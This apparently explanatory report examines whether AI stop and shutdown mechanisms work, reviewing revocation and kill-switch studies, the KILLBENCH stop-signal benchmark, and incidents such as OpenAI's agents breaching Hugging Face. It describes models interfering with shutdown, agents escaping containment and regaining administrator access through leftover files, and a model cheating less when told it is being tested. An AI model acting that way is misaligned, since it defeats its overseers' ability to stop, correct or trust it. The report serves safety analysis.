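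With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live-model runs leaked, and the gate blocked every failure that Khan measured in the six frameworks. A gate that refused everything would do equally well on that test, so he also checked that it let legitimate work through. In 20 customer-service episodes with automatic approval, all 20 sensitive actions went ahead, each delayed by about a thousandth of a second. His checks also found two bugs in the gate, one of which could have released an action twice, and he fixed both.

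All this depends on every action passing through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool's actions bypass the gate without warning. Khan's remedy is to have the operating system block every network connection except the one to the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly the first time the agent uses it. Actions that go through shared files or other programs on the same computer need separate restrictions. The gate also cannot recall a payment it has already released. If the gate breaks down, all gated work stops until someone repairs it.

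This lets the invoice company split one broad claim into two that it can test separately: the gate follows its rules, and the agent can make payments only through the gate. Khan's results support the first. The company would have to show that the second holds for its own systems, for example by giving the agent an unconnected tool and checking that the tool cannot reach the bank.

### Whether a withdrawn permission stops working

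After someone withdraws an agent's authority, a gate can refuse the agent only if it has been notified. Large systems have many gates, or gateways, and each may keep its own copy of an agent's permissions to avoid consulting a central login server every time. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when only some gates are notified.

The researchers rented 16 servers and set up eight gateways. A login server sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver passed it on to four gateways. In the faulty condition, they cut only the connection between the second receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation. The researchers then attempted 225 actions, each of which would write a file or a database entry.

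When the connection was cut, 112 of the 225 actions took effect, exactly those assigned to the four gateways that had lost contact. None took effect while the connection was working or after the researchers restored it. The results were the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of servers. The share was about 50% because half the gateways in this layout lost contact, so it does not indicate how often such faults occur.

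The experiment illustrates a simple proof. Up to when the receivers store the revocation, the records are the same whether or not the revocation ever reaches the gateways. A rule based only on those records must give the same answer in both cases, so it will either report success when the agent can still act or never report success. Telling the cases apart requires checking the gateways and the effects.

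Liu and colleagues compared three such rules on eight test cases, and the revocation was complete in only one. Declaring it complete once the receivers had stored it led to seven false announcements of success. Waiting for a receipt from every gateway still led to five, partly because an action may get through before the last receipt arrives. Liu and colleagues' own rule, which also requires evidence that no action took effect during a fixed period, led to none. They had designed the cases to test their own software, so the comparison is more useful for explaining the errors than for estimating how common they are.

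They also revoked a live agent's authority while it was working, running ten tasks twice in each condition. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent tried 31 more calls and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation got only as far as the receivers, the agent made 344 more calls, which produced 145 changes to files and databases. The difference is partly due to the agent's reaction, since an agent whose calls keep being refused may soon give up. The agent used a small model and passed the benchmark's own check in only 4 of 60 runs, so a more capable agent might do more in the same situation.

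The fence that Zhu and Wang proposed closes the gap at the point where an outside service accepts the action. In their simulation, it blocked an action that the agent had already scheduled. It also still worked after a restart, and against a second copy of the program that had loaded the old permissions before the withdrawal. A separate checking program rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified. The simulation included only one or two runs of each kind, too few to estimate a failure rate.

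### Which sub-agents should lose their authority

Before delivering a revocation, someone has to work out which agents it affects. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) addresses the case in which several agents have delegated work to the same sub-agent. For example, a planning agent and a billing agent might each authorise a checking agent, which authorises a currency converter. If the company withdraws only the planning agent's delegation, the checking agent and the converter should keep working, because the billing agent still authorises the checking agent.

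The general rule treats the delegations as a map, *G*, and the withdrawn delegation as one link on it, *e*. If reach(*G*) is the set of agents that can trace their authority back to an original source, then:

Agents that lose authority = reach(*G*) minus reach(*G* without *e*)

This assumes that any one valid chain of delegation is enough. A company that required both the planner and the billing agent to approve the checker would need a different rule.

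Common methods stop either too many agents or too few. One method cuts off everything below the withdrawn link, which would wrongly stop the checker and the converter. Another follows the links only within one organisation's records, so it misses a sub-agent that runs at another company. The researchers replayed 500 recorded LangGraph runs, covering 25 combinations of workflow and input. In 13 of those combinations, a sub-agent had more than one source of authority. Their method kept all 320 shared sub-agents that still had another valid source, whereas cutting off everything below the link would have stopped them all.

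A more dangerous mistake for an emergency stop is to consider simultaneous withdrawals one at a time. Suppose an engineer withdraws the planner's and the billing agent's delegations together. When the software considers the planner's withdrawal, it leaves the checker's access in place because the billing agent still authorises it. It does the same for the billing agent's withdrawal because the planner still authorises the checker. The software therefore revokes nothing, although the checker no longer has any valid authority. The invoice company can test for this by withdrawing several delegations with a single command and then trying every sub-agent's login.

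In an emergency, stopping too many agents is usually better than missing one. Precision matters more for a narrow stop, such as one for a single customer. *VERA* only calculates which agents should lose their authority, so an operator would still need tests like the gateway experiment to check whether they actually do.

### A kill switch that an agent tries to remove

Most of Khan's tests do not include anything that tries to defeat the stop. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, tested a control against a program built to escape it. Their kernel is a separate program that must authorise every consequential action an agent takes. The agent will not start if the kernel is missing, and it must stop acting if it loses contact with the kernel for too long. The operator uses the kill switch by setting the agent's permitted level of autonomy to zero.

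Dobrin and Chmiel work for ARYA Labs, which runs an AI system that modifies its own software. They made a replica of it and added an adversary that repeatedly tried to rewrite the parts that keep the system under control, mixing these attempts with harmless changes. Of 1,000 attempted changes, the system's kernel refused all 704 that targeted those parts and allowed the other 296. They then turned on the kill switch, and the kernel refused all 300 further changes, including 91 harmless ones that it would normally have allowed.

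If the 300 attempts were independent and resembled real emergencies, they would support a failure rate below 1%, by the calculation used earlier for 299 clean trials. But a single rule in the software blocked them all, so they provide much less evidence than 300 separate emergencies would. The adversary also used only the kinds of attack its designers had thought of, and they assumed it could not read the operator's secret key. A company whose agent might find that key would have to test that case separately.

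The experiment measured the kernel's decisions. Dobrin and Chmiel state that they did not confirm whether the changes the kernel authorised persisted in the system. An outsider could check the kill switch by comparing the system's files before and after the 300 refusals, just as the gateway researchers inspected files and database entries instead of trusting the gateways' replies. The test also did not cover work that the agent had sent elsewhere before the operator turned on the switch.

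Proof can support one part of the design more strongly than testing can. The kernel's developers used an automated checker to examine every possible input to the small function that decides whether a request may proceed after a loss of contact. This proved that the function never allows a request it should refuse. The proof covers only that function, so the rest of the system still needs tests. When the developers translated the kernel into another programming language, the old and new versions gave matching results on all 1,000 prepared requests. After the new version went into service, the first full daily comparison found nine differences that an earlier sample-based check had missed.

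### Stop signals that a model has to obey

A website owner who finds a stranger's agent collecting customers' addresses can only change what the agent reads, because the owner cannot end the agent's program or revoke its keys. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), Lee, Kim and Park built KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures whether text on a web page can make such an agent stop. They expanded it in 2026.

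KILLBENCH contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, cybercrime and the collection of personal data, directed at websites in a closed test environment. The researchers placed a stop signal on the second page each agent visited, so any agent that got that far would read it. They tried four kinds of signal: a direct command to stop, a legal warning citing real statutes, a string of characters optimised against another model, and AutoGuard, a text that software selected by trial and error to persuade models that their task was illegitimate.

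Some agents refuse a harmful request before they see any signal. To avoid giving the signal credit for those refusals, the researchers calculate:

Halt rate = *K* / (1 − *I*)

Here *K* is the share of all runs in which the agent stops as soon as it reads the signal, and *I* is the share in which it refuses beforehand. If the agent refuses at the outset in 40 of 100 runs and stops at the signal in another 30, the halt rate is 30/60, or 50%.

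AutoGuard's average halt rate across all models and types of agent was 47.1%, compared with 46.3% for the direct command, 22.6% for the legal warning and 3.7% for the optimised string. Rates also differed greatly between models, with an average across the four signals of 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma 4. The best single result was 98%, for AutoGuard against an agent that used Grok 4.3 and could also process images. When the researchers told agents in advance to ignore stop signals, an instruction that anyone setting up a malicious agent can add, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16.4% and the direct command's to 7.7%.

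The signals also stopped agents doing harmless tasks. Without a signal, an agent using GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of 250 such tasks. It completed 22% with AutoGuard on the page and less than 1% with the direct command. Lee and colleagues suggest placing signals only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. This would limit the disruption to legitimate visitors but would not make the signals more selective.

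These halt rates are probably higher than a website owner would see, because a real agent might never visit the page or might discard the text before the model reads it. The researchers ran each combination only once, and they recorded whether the agent stopped, not whether it had already done harm. Developers also try to make agents ignore instructions planted in web pages, because attackers use them to take control. As agents get better at this, stop signals in web pages may work less well. The invoice company has no reason to rely on such a signal for its own agent, because it can simply end the agent's program.

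### Models that interfere with a shutdown

Other experiments test whether a model will interfere with a mechanism that would otherwise stop it. The best-known results are from 2025, when Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* that some models interfered in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to. The rate varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions.

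Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had challenged Palisade's earlier trials that year. They argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, and might have been trying to work out which mattered more. When they told the models that the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped in every model they tested. Palisade's later trials also included clearer instructions, which reduced the interference in many models, but some still interfered.

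The dispute is mainly about why models block shutdown. For an operator, a model that does so because it misread its instructions is as hard to stop as one that does so to keep running, although the first may be easier to correct. In the 2026 study ShutdownMod, some models carried on after verifying that a stop order was genuine, which suggests that the problem persists in some newer models. These rates do not transfer to a company's own agent, because they depend heavily on the model and the wording, and because some models recognise that they are being tested. Dobrin and Chmiel cite Palisade's findings as a reason to keep the stop control out of the model's reach, which would help whatever the motive.

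### Which links the studies tested

None of these studies tested whether a problem would be detected or whether people would order a stop in time. In most of them, the researchers gave the order themselves at a planned time.

| Study | Links tested | What the study left out |
|---|---|---|
| Khan, six frameworks | Halting; end of effects; safe state (repeated actions only) | How often the failures occur in real use |
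| Liu and colleagues, gateways | Delivery; end of effects; confirmation | How often gateways lose contact |
| Zhu and Wang, fences | End of effects; confirmation | Real outside services |
| Liu and colleagues, *VERA* | End of effects (whose authority should end) | Delivery of the revocation |
| Dobrin and Chmiel, safety kernel | Decision (forged orders only); halting (attempts to disable the control, and new changes) | Whether authorised changes persisted; work already sent elsewhere |
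| Lee and colleagues, KILLBENCH | Halting, where it depends on the model's cooperation | Delivery, since every signal was in the agent's path |
| Shutdown-resistance experiments | Halting, where the model can interfere | Stop controls that the model cannot reach |

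## Which steps have failed in real incidents?

Real incidents also involve noticing the danger and deciding to stop, the two steps that the experiments above mostly left out. Three cases from 2026 have records detailed enough to time the steps: a break-in by OpenAI's agents, a government order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and an escalator accident.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face during tests of their hacking ability. The times below are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. A second account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), focuses on 7 to 13 July. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to write it. They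 did not examine the company's response or check its report. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI also declined to give its logs to two members of Congress. Most of the times for events inside the company therefore rely on OpenAI's own account.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | Detection |
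| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. | Decision |
| 5 July | After agents overload an internal service, responders take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. | End of effects |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume. | Safe state |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet again. | Safe state |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. | None (the harm itself) |
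| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has removed an intruder it cannot identify. | End of effects |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems. | Detection |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests. | Halting |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks all new runs of the test and connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. | Delivery |
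| 23 July | Staff report that everything using the main model's family has shut down. | Confirmation |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version from that family and shuts it down. | Delivery, confirmation |

OpenAI's staff had three warnings before the breach, so detection only partly failed. But the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report published the same day says they "could have".

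The clearest failure was the decision on 27 June. A real alarm reached the on-call staff, who correctly traced it to a hacking test but advised against stopping the test. Two weeks later, agents were taking data from Hugging Face. OpenAI does not give the reasons for the advice, but suspicious behaviour may have looked normal in a test designed to measure hacking.

OpenAI did act on 5 July, but it restarted the tests too soon. Responders repaired the weaknesses they had found, so a restart check that covered only known faults would have passed. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. OpenAI says it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for its ability to contain the agents.

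Hugging Face, by contrast, could not halt the agents, because they ran on someone else's computers. It could only stop their effects on its own systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the weaknesses the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. The disclosure does not give the time of the first alarm. The intruder moved through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend cover had been weaker.

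Hugging Face's defenders removed the intruder from their servers, but it is uncertain how much this did to end the attack, which may already have been weakening. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and could not establish why. Activity on the message board then fell sharply towards the end of 13 July.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not learn until 20 July that the intruder was its own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's reconstruction of the events from a conference talk, reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its agents had collected. It learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

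By then OpenAI was stopping the agents on its own systems. On 19 July, responders took five hours and 34 minutes after the alarm to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and created an administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the tests. They removed 22 such accounts in total.

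Besides accounts, earlier agents had left material in storage. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different model and used that material to regain administrator access. An inventory of running agents would not have revealed this risk, because the material was in a file.

The last failure was in the confirmation step. The version that OpenAI found on 29 July had little traffic, so a hurried search was likely to miss it. According to the technical report, OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, which is hard to reconcile with the report of a complete shutdown two days earlier.

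### The thirty-minute rule

Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who respond to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test kept running while it was unclear whether the alert was false.

The rule might have changed the outcome that day, since the alert was true and staff could hardly have shown it was false. But OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and the June alert came from a network security tool. It is also unclear from OpenAI's account whether the alert would have counted as severe enough for the rule to apply.

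On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, about two hours before agents read the stored secrets. But staff only later connected the alert to the hacking tests, so at 12:33 they might not have known what to pause. For the rule to work, staff need a quick way to find out which activity caused an alert.

OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, and if the team had followed the new 30-minute rule, it would have ordered a pause about a day before the agents obtained any of Hugging Face's data. But the statement covers only detection, and the rule covers the decision to pause. Neither shows that a stop order would have reached every agent or ended the effects of the agents' actions.

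The statement is a claim about what would have happened under different conditions, because the monitors did not run on these tests in July. OpenAI applied its monitoring to the records afterwards, and during the investigation it used hindsight to increase the share of such behaviour that the monitor catches. If the current system includes those improvements, it may have been tuned to the same incident it is said to detect. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that paged staff every hour would also have paged them a day before the breach. A better test would mix ordinary work with planted misbehaviour of kinds that the monitor's developers have not seen.

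### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure.

Officials spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told the outlet that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes but no details of the threat. The deadline passed, and a written order arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access to Fable at about 10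 p.m., and an outside user's log in a blog post by Willison (2026) shows access ending at 9.59.

The evidence for the order was disputed from the start. The government pointed to a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. If Anthropic was right, something close to a false alarm prompted the most visible AI shutdown of the year.

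Press reports differ on who sent the letter. Axios attributed it to the White House, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic objected to the written order but complied with it. An operator that insists on authenticating an order has to allow time for that, and a phone call with a 90-minute deadline leaves little time to do it.

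The stop worked once Anthropic acted. Users lost access to both models within about four hours and 40 minutes of the letter, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. This was easier than stopping OpenAI's agents, since Anthropic controlled access to the models, and nothing suggests that either model resisted. The user's log is independent evidence for one account, but it doesn't cover other accounts or work that customers' agents had already sent elsewhere.

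The shutdown was not precise enough. The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Anthropic cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its systems already distinguished between models, so it could stop these two without stopping its others, but they did not distinguish between citizens and foreigners. The invoice company would have the same problem if someone ordered it to stop payments to suppliers in one country and its records did not show where each supplier was based.

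Service returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, with temporary limits on use under some subscriptions. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow as quickly as possible, according to the announcement quoted by Search Engine Journal.

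Before full access returned, Anthropic had trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass that had prompted the order. Perez describes this as a kind of structured reopening that current rules on stopping AI barely cover. Like OpenAI on 7 July, Anthropic had repaired the fault it knew about. But it needed an outside authority's agreement to restart, and a limited group regained access first, so an inadequate repair would have exposed fewer users initially.

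### The escalator at Davis station

The escalator accident near Boston involved none of these technical difficulties. A man fell shortly before five in the morning and was trapped, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5.21.

Two of the riders pulled at the man briefly before moving on, according to press reports that Perez cites. Perez also cites research on security camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The research covers conflicts rather than accidents, but it is evidence against the idea that people in public places don't care. The two riders noticed that something was wrong and tried to help, but they did not connect the problem with the button, so the failure came between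 detection and decision.

The escalator's stop button would have passed an inspection that morning. Everyone present had the authority to stop the escalator, but no rider was responsible for doing so. OpenAI did have on-call staff responsible for responding to alarms, and they advised against a stop. Assigning someone the task would therefore address only the escalator failure.

Encouraging people to stop a machine whenever they are in doubt can also cause harm. Perez points out that an escalator that halts suddenly can injure its riders. A rule like OpenAI's is easier to justify where a pause mainly means lost time and money. For an AI system that runs part of a hospital or a power grid, the operator would first have to make pausing safe.

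### 1,213 incidents

Three cases are too few to show which failures are common. Perez analysed about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm and kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of those (about 970), Perez found no instance of the system being stopped.

For incidents where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, the analysis also identified what was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly something legal or institutional, such as the authority to order a stop. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system. As a hypothetical example of the first kind, a website may be able to delete a false accusation written by a chatbot, but the person accused has no power to make it do so. The owner of a runaway agent has the right to stop it but may have no way to reach all its copies.

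Two language models from different laboratories independently classified the incidents. Perez had fixed the classification protocol in advance, which prevents a researcher from changing the categories to suit the theory after seeing the results. Using a second model helps catch errors specific to the first.

Two models can still make the same mistake, because developers train them on much of the same text. Both also rely on the written account of an incident, so if the account omits that a company quietly switched something off, both may record that no stop occurred. Agreement between them is also weaker evidence when one answer is so common, because they will often agree by chance. If each model labelled 80% of incidents "no stop" at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Deciding what was missing is even harder, because it requires judging what would have made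 a stop possible.

The 80% figure means that stops rarely feature in the known cases of harm, which is a reason to ask whether anyone was in a position to order one. It does not mean that shutdown mechanisms fail four times out of five, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out most of the stops that worked early enough to prevent harm. The collection also includes cases in which nobody tried to stop anything, or in which the harm was over before anyone could.

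The Davis accident and the events of 27 June do not fit well into the division between authority and technical capacity. The riders had a button and permission to press it, and OpenAI's staff could have had the test stopped. The term "institutional" might cover bad judgement and poor communication between teams, but these need different remedies from a lack of authority, because engineers with full authority and a working control may still not use it.

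### Turning incidents into tests

Incidents show how people make decisions when an alarm is real and a stop would interrupt work that matters to them, which a drill can only approximate. They also reveal failure modes that nobody had thought to list. An analyst working through the shutdown chain in May might well have failed to anticipate an order that divided users by nationality, or a file that let one model's agents continue the work of another model's agents.

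Nobody can rerun an incident with one condition changed, so METR could not determine what ended so many runs on 12 July. In the gateway experiment, by contrast, the researchers could cut a connection and restore it. Tests can also produce a failure rate, because the tester knows how many attempts there were. OpenAI's stop on 19 July gives only one response time, and the next could be much shorter or longer.

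An operator can combine the two by rebuilding parts of other companies' incidents on its own system. The invoice company could use these cases for four tests:

- The drill director plants a forbidden payment while the agent is undergoing a routine test, so that the duty engineers have an easy excuse to ignore the alarm, as OpenAI's staff may have had on 27 June.
- An engineer receives an order to stop payments to suppliers in one country. The testers check that those payments stop and that all the others continue.
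- A tester leaves a harmless copy of the agent running with almost no traffic, and counts the days until someone finds it.
- One agent saves a working test login in shared storage before the stop. Afterwards, a different agent tries to use it.

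## If every step passes its test, does the whole mechanism work?

Suppose the invoice company runs all its tests, including the four it took from other companies' incidents, and every link passes. Each pass shows that one link usually works. A shutdown needs all seven links to work in the same emergency, so the company still has to work out how reliable the whole mechanism is.

### Seven links in a row

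Suppose each link works in 99% of emergencies. If the links fail independently, all seven work in about 93% of emergencies (0.99^7), so the chain would fail in about one emergency in 15.

Even if the company doesn't know whether the failures are independent, it can bound the chance that at least one of the seven links fails. That chance is at least 1%, which is each link's own chance of failing, and it would be that low only if all seven always failed together. It is at most 7%, the sum of the seven separate chances, which it would reach if no two links ever failed in the same emergency.

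Assuming the links are independent gives 6.8%, which is close to the upper limit, so the assumption does little harm here. The company can avoid it by measuring how often each link works when the earlier ones have worked, for example by testing halting only on copies that received the order. Multiplying those figures gives the exact probability that the whole mechanism works, even if the links are not independent.

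For the whole chain to work 99% of the time, each link could fail only about once in 700 emergencies.

### Confidence in seven results at once

A link's failure rate is different from the company's confidence in that rate. As calculated earlier, 299 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that a link fails less than 1% of the time, but a link that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

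Any of the seven links could pass its test by luck even though its failure rate is above the bound. The risk that at least one does could be as high as 7 × 5% = 35%, so the company can be only 65% confident that all seven bounds hold. To get back to 95%, it has to cut the risk for each link to a seventh of 5%, which takes 492 clean trials per link instead of 299, or 3,444 in all.

Adding those seven bounds shows that the chain fails less than 7% of the time. The company could show the same with 42 drills of the entire chain, from the forbidden payment to the verifier's verdict, if none failed, because a chain that failed 7% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Pooling the link trials can give a tighter bound, but only if each link behaves the same when the whole chain runs as it did in its own test.

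Full drills need no such assumption, but at one unannounced drill a week, 42 of them take nearly ten months.

### Two ways to stop

The company can also add a second way of stopping the agent. If either way is enough on its own, the stop fails only when both fail. Two independent ways that each fail 1% of the time would fail together once in 10,000 emergencies.

Routes are seldom that independent. Both may use the same login server, or both may need the same engineer to answer a phone. One fault that disables several safeguards is a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of each route's failures that come from a cause which also disables the other route. If each route fails with probability *p*, then:

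Probability that both fail ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. If a tenth of failures share a cause, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one in 925. This is almost eleven times the probability if all failures were independent.

Nearly all of the remaining risk is in the first term, so adding a third route with the same weakness would improve the figure only to about one in 1,000. Halving β would improve it to about one in 1,700. A less reliable second route can be the better choice if it has nothing in common with the first. If it failed 5% of the time, the joint failure rate would be one in 2,000.

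No AI operator appears to have published records that could be used to estimate β for stop controls, so the value of one tenth is only an illustration. The model also fits less well when an agent resists, because the agent itself can be the shared cause. An agent with the kind of access that OpenAI's agents gained on 19 July might interfere with both the alarm and the stop control in the same hour and for the same reason.

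### Seven alignment techniques compared

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how much failures overlap among alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems behave as people intend. They begin with a similar calculation, using ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and in 10% of cases if their failures always coincided.

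They then compared seven techniques with seven general failure modes. Three of the techniques are relatively cheap and fit the way companies already train models:

- learning from human ratings of a model's answers
- learning from another AI's ratings
- having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model.

Any of these three might fail if capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly, if a model learns early to fake good behaviour, or if narrow training on something harmful makes it misbehave widely. All three also depend on work being easier to check than to do, and on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations. The two that use AI supervisors can also fail if the AIs collude.

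Other techniques have different weaknesses. "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, avoids most of the seven failure modes, but it would probably be less capable, so companies would have a strong reason not to use it. Debate and representation engineering largely make up for each other's weaknesses. In debate, AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose deception. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activity and doesn't depend on a judge. But both rely on training carrying over safely, as does every other technique except Scientist AI.

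Dung and Mai based the comparison on reasoning rather than experiments, and they call it exploratory. Their table and text are inconsistent about whether deception and collusion threaten one technique, iterated amplification. We also can't infer from a shared weakness how often two techniques would fail together, so the table can't supply a value for β. It does give a reason to be suspicious of a company that counts several similar kinds of training as separate layers of protection.

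The invoice company could make the same kind of table for its stop routes.

| Possible shared cause | Send a stop order to the agent's program | End the process through the cloud account | Have the bank block all automated payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy is missing from the inventory | Fails | Fails | Works |
| The login for a customer's cloud account has expired | Fails | Fails | Works |
| The agent has administrator rights on its server | May fail | Works | Works |
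| Neither duty engineer answers | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If the company already uses stop orders, adding the cloud route protects it against one of these four causes, while adding the bank route protects it against three. But the bank route also holds up legitimate payments and leaves the agent running. Only an automatic trigger would protect against the cause in the last row.

### A link missing from the list

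These calculations don't account for any danger the company has left out. A company that had never thought of leftover files like those at OpenAI could pass every test on its list and still miss the files.

One response is to state completeness as a separate claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from eight numbered claims about misaligned models, and the seventh is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Critics can then argue against that claim directly by pointing to a single serious omission.

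The company can also estimate how many failure modes it has missed. Suppose two teams list failure modes without consulting each other. One finds 20 and the other finds 15, with ten on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failure modes, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. But the estimate is likely to be too low, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

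In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept that hazard analysis is "not an exact science" even at its best. They look to aviation, where airlines report incidents promptly, investigators study them and regulators order repairs. They cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

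That reasoning suits faults that stay the same until someone repairs them, but it is weaker for an agent that searches for another way out. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it found on 5 July, and its agents were back on the internet three days later.

The objection is therefore partly right. An operator can claim that its list covers every failure mode that two teams, past incidents and its own drills have revealed. It should also count new kinds of failure as they turn up. If they keep appearing at the same rate, the list is far from complete.

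### Links that pass alone and fail together

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component failures, in which a part breaks, from system failures, in which parts that each work as specified combine to cause harm. They class the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the CrowdStrike outage as wholly or partly system failures. They argue that in such failures engineers have often drawn the system's boundary too narrowly, leaving out the people and organisations around the machine.

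The invoice company's shutdown mechanism could fail even if each of its seven links works on its own. In the delivery test, the stop order reaches every copy of the agent by using the company's login to its customers' cloud accounts. In the end-of-effects test, a single command revokes every login associated with the agent. During a real emergency, an engineer gives both commands at once. The revocation takes effect first and cancels the login that the stop order needs, so the copies in customers' accounts keep running.

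Full drills can reveal this if the engineers sometimes give commands in an unusual order. An analyst can also look for such conflicts on paper by checking, for each of the 21 pairs among the seven links, whether one link changes something the other needs. By listing the logins that each link uses, an analyst would have found this conflict in an afternoon. Checking pairs can still miss conflicts that involve three or more links, and there are 35 possible groups of three.

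The company would do better to prevent the conflict, if it can, by giving the stop order its own login that no other command can revoke. Adding more safeguards, however, can create new conflicts. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which reduces the danger from fire but creates new hazards if it fails. The company should therefore repeat its full drills after adding a second stop route, even if the original route has not changed.

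### Models that recognise a test

All the calculations above assume that trials resemble real emergencies. A capable model may undermine that assumption by behaving well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

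The 96% figure measures how often the model raised the question, which it might do without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. In 43% of transcripts, internal signs linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

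A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and an explicit announcement is a stronger clue than most tests contain. Still, someone who had tested Fable 5.2 only with the line would have put its cheating rate at about 7%, and more trials of the same kind would have made them more confident in that figure.

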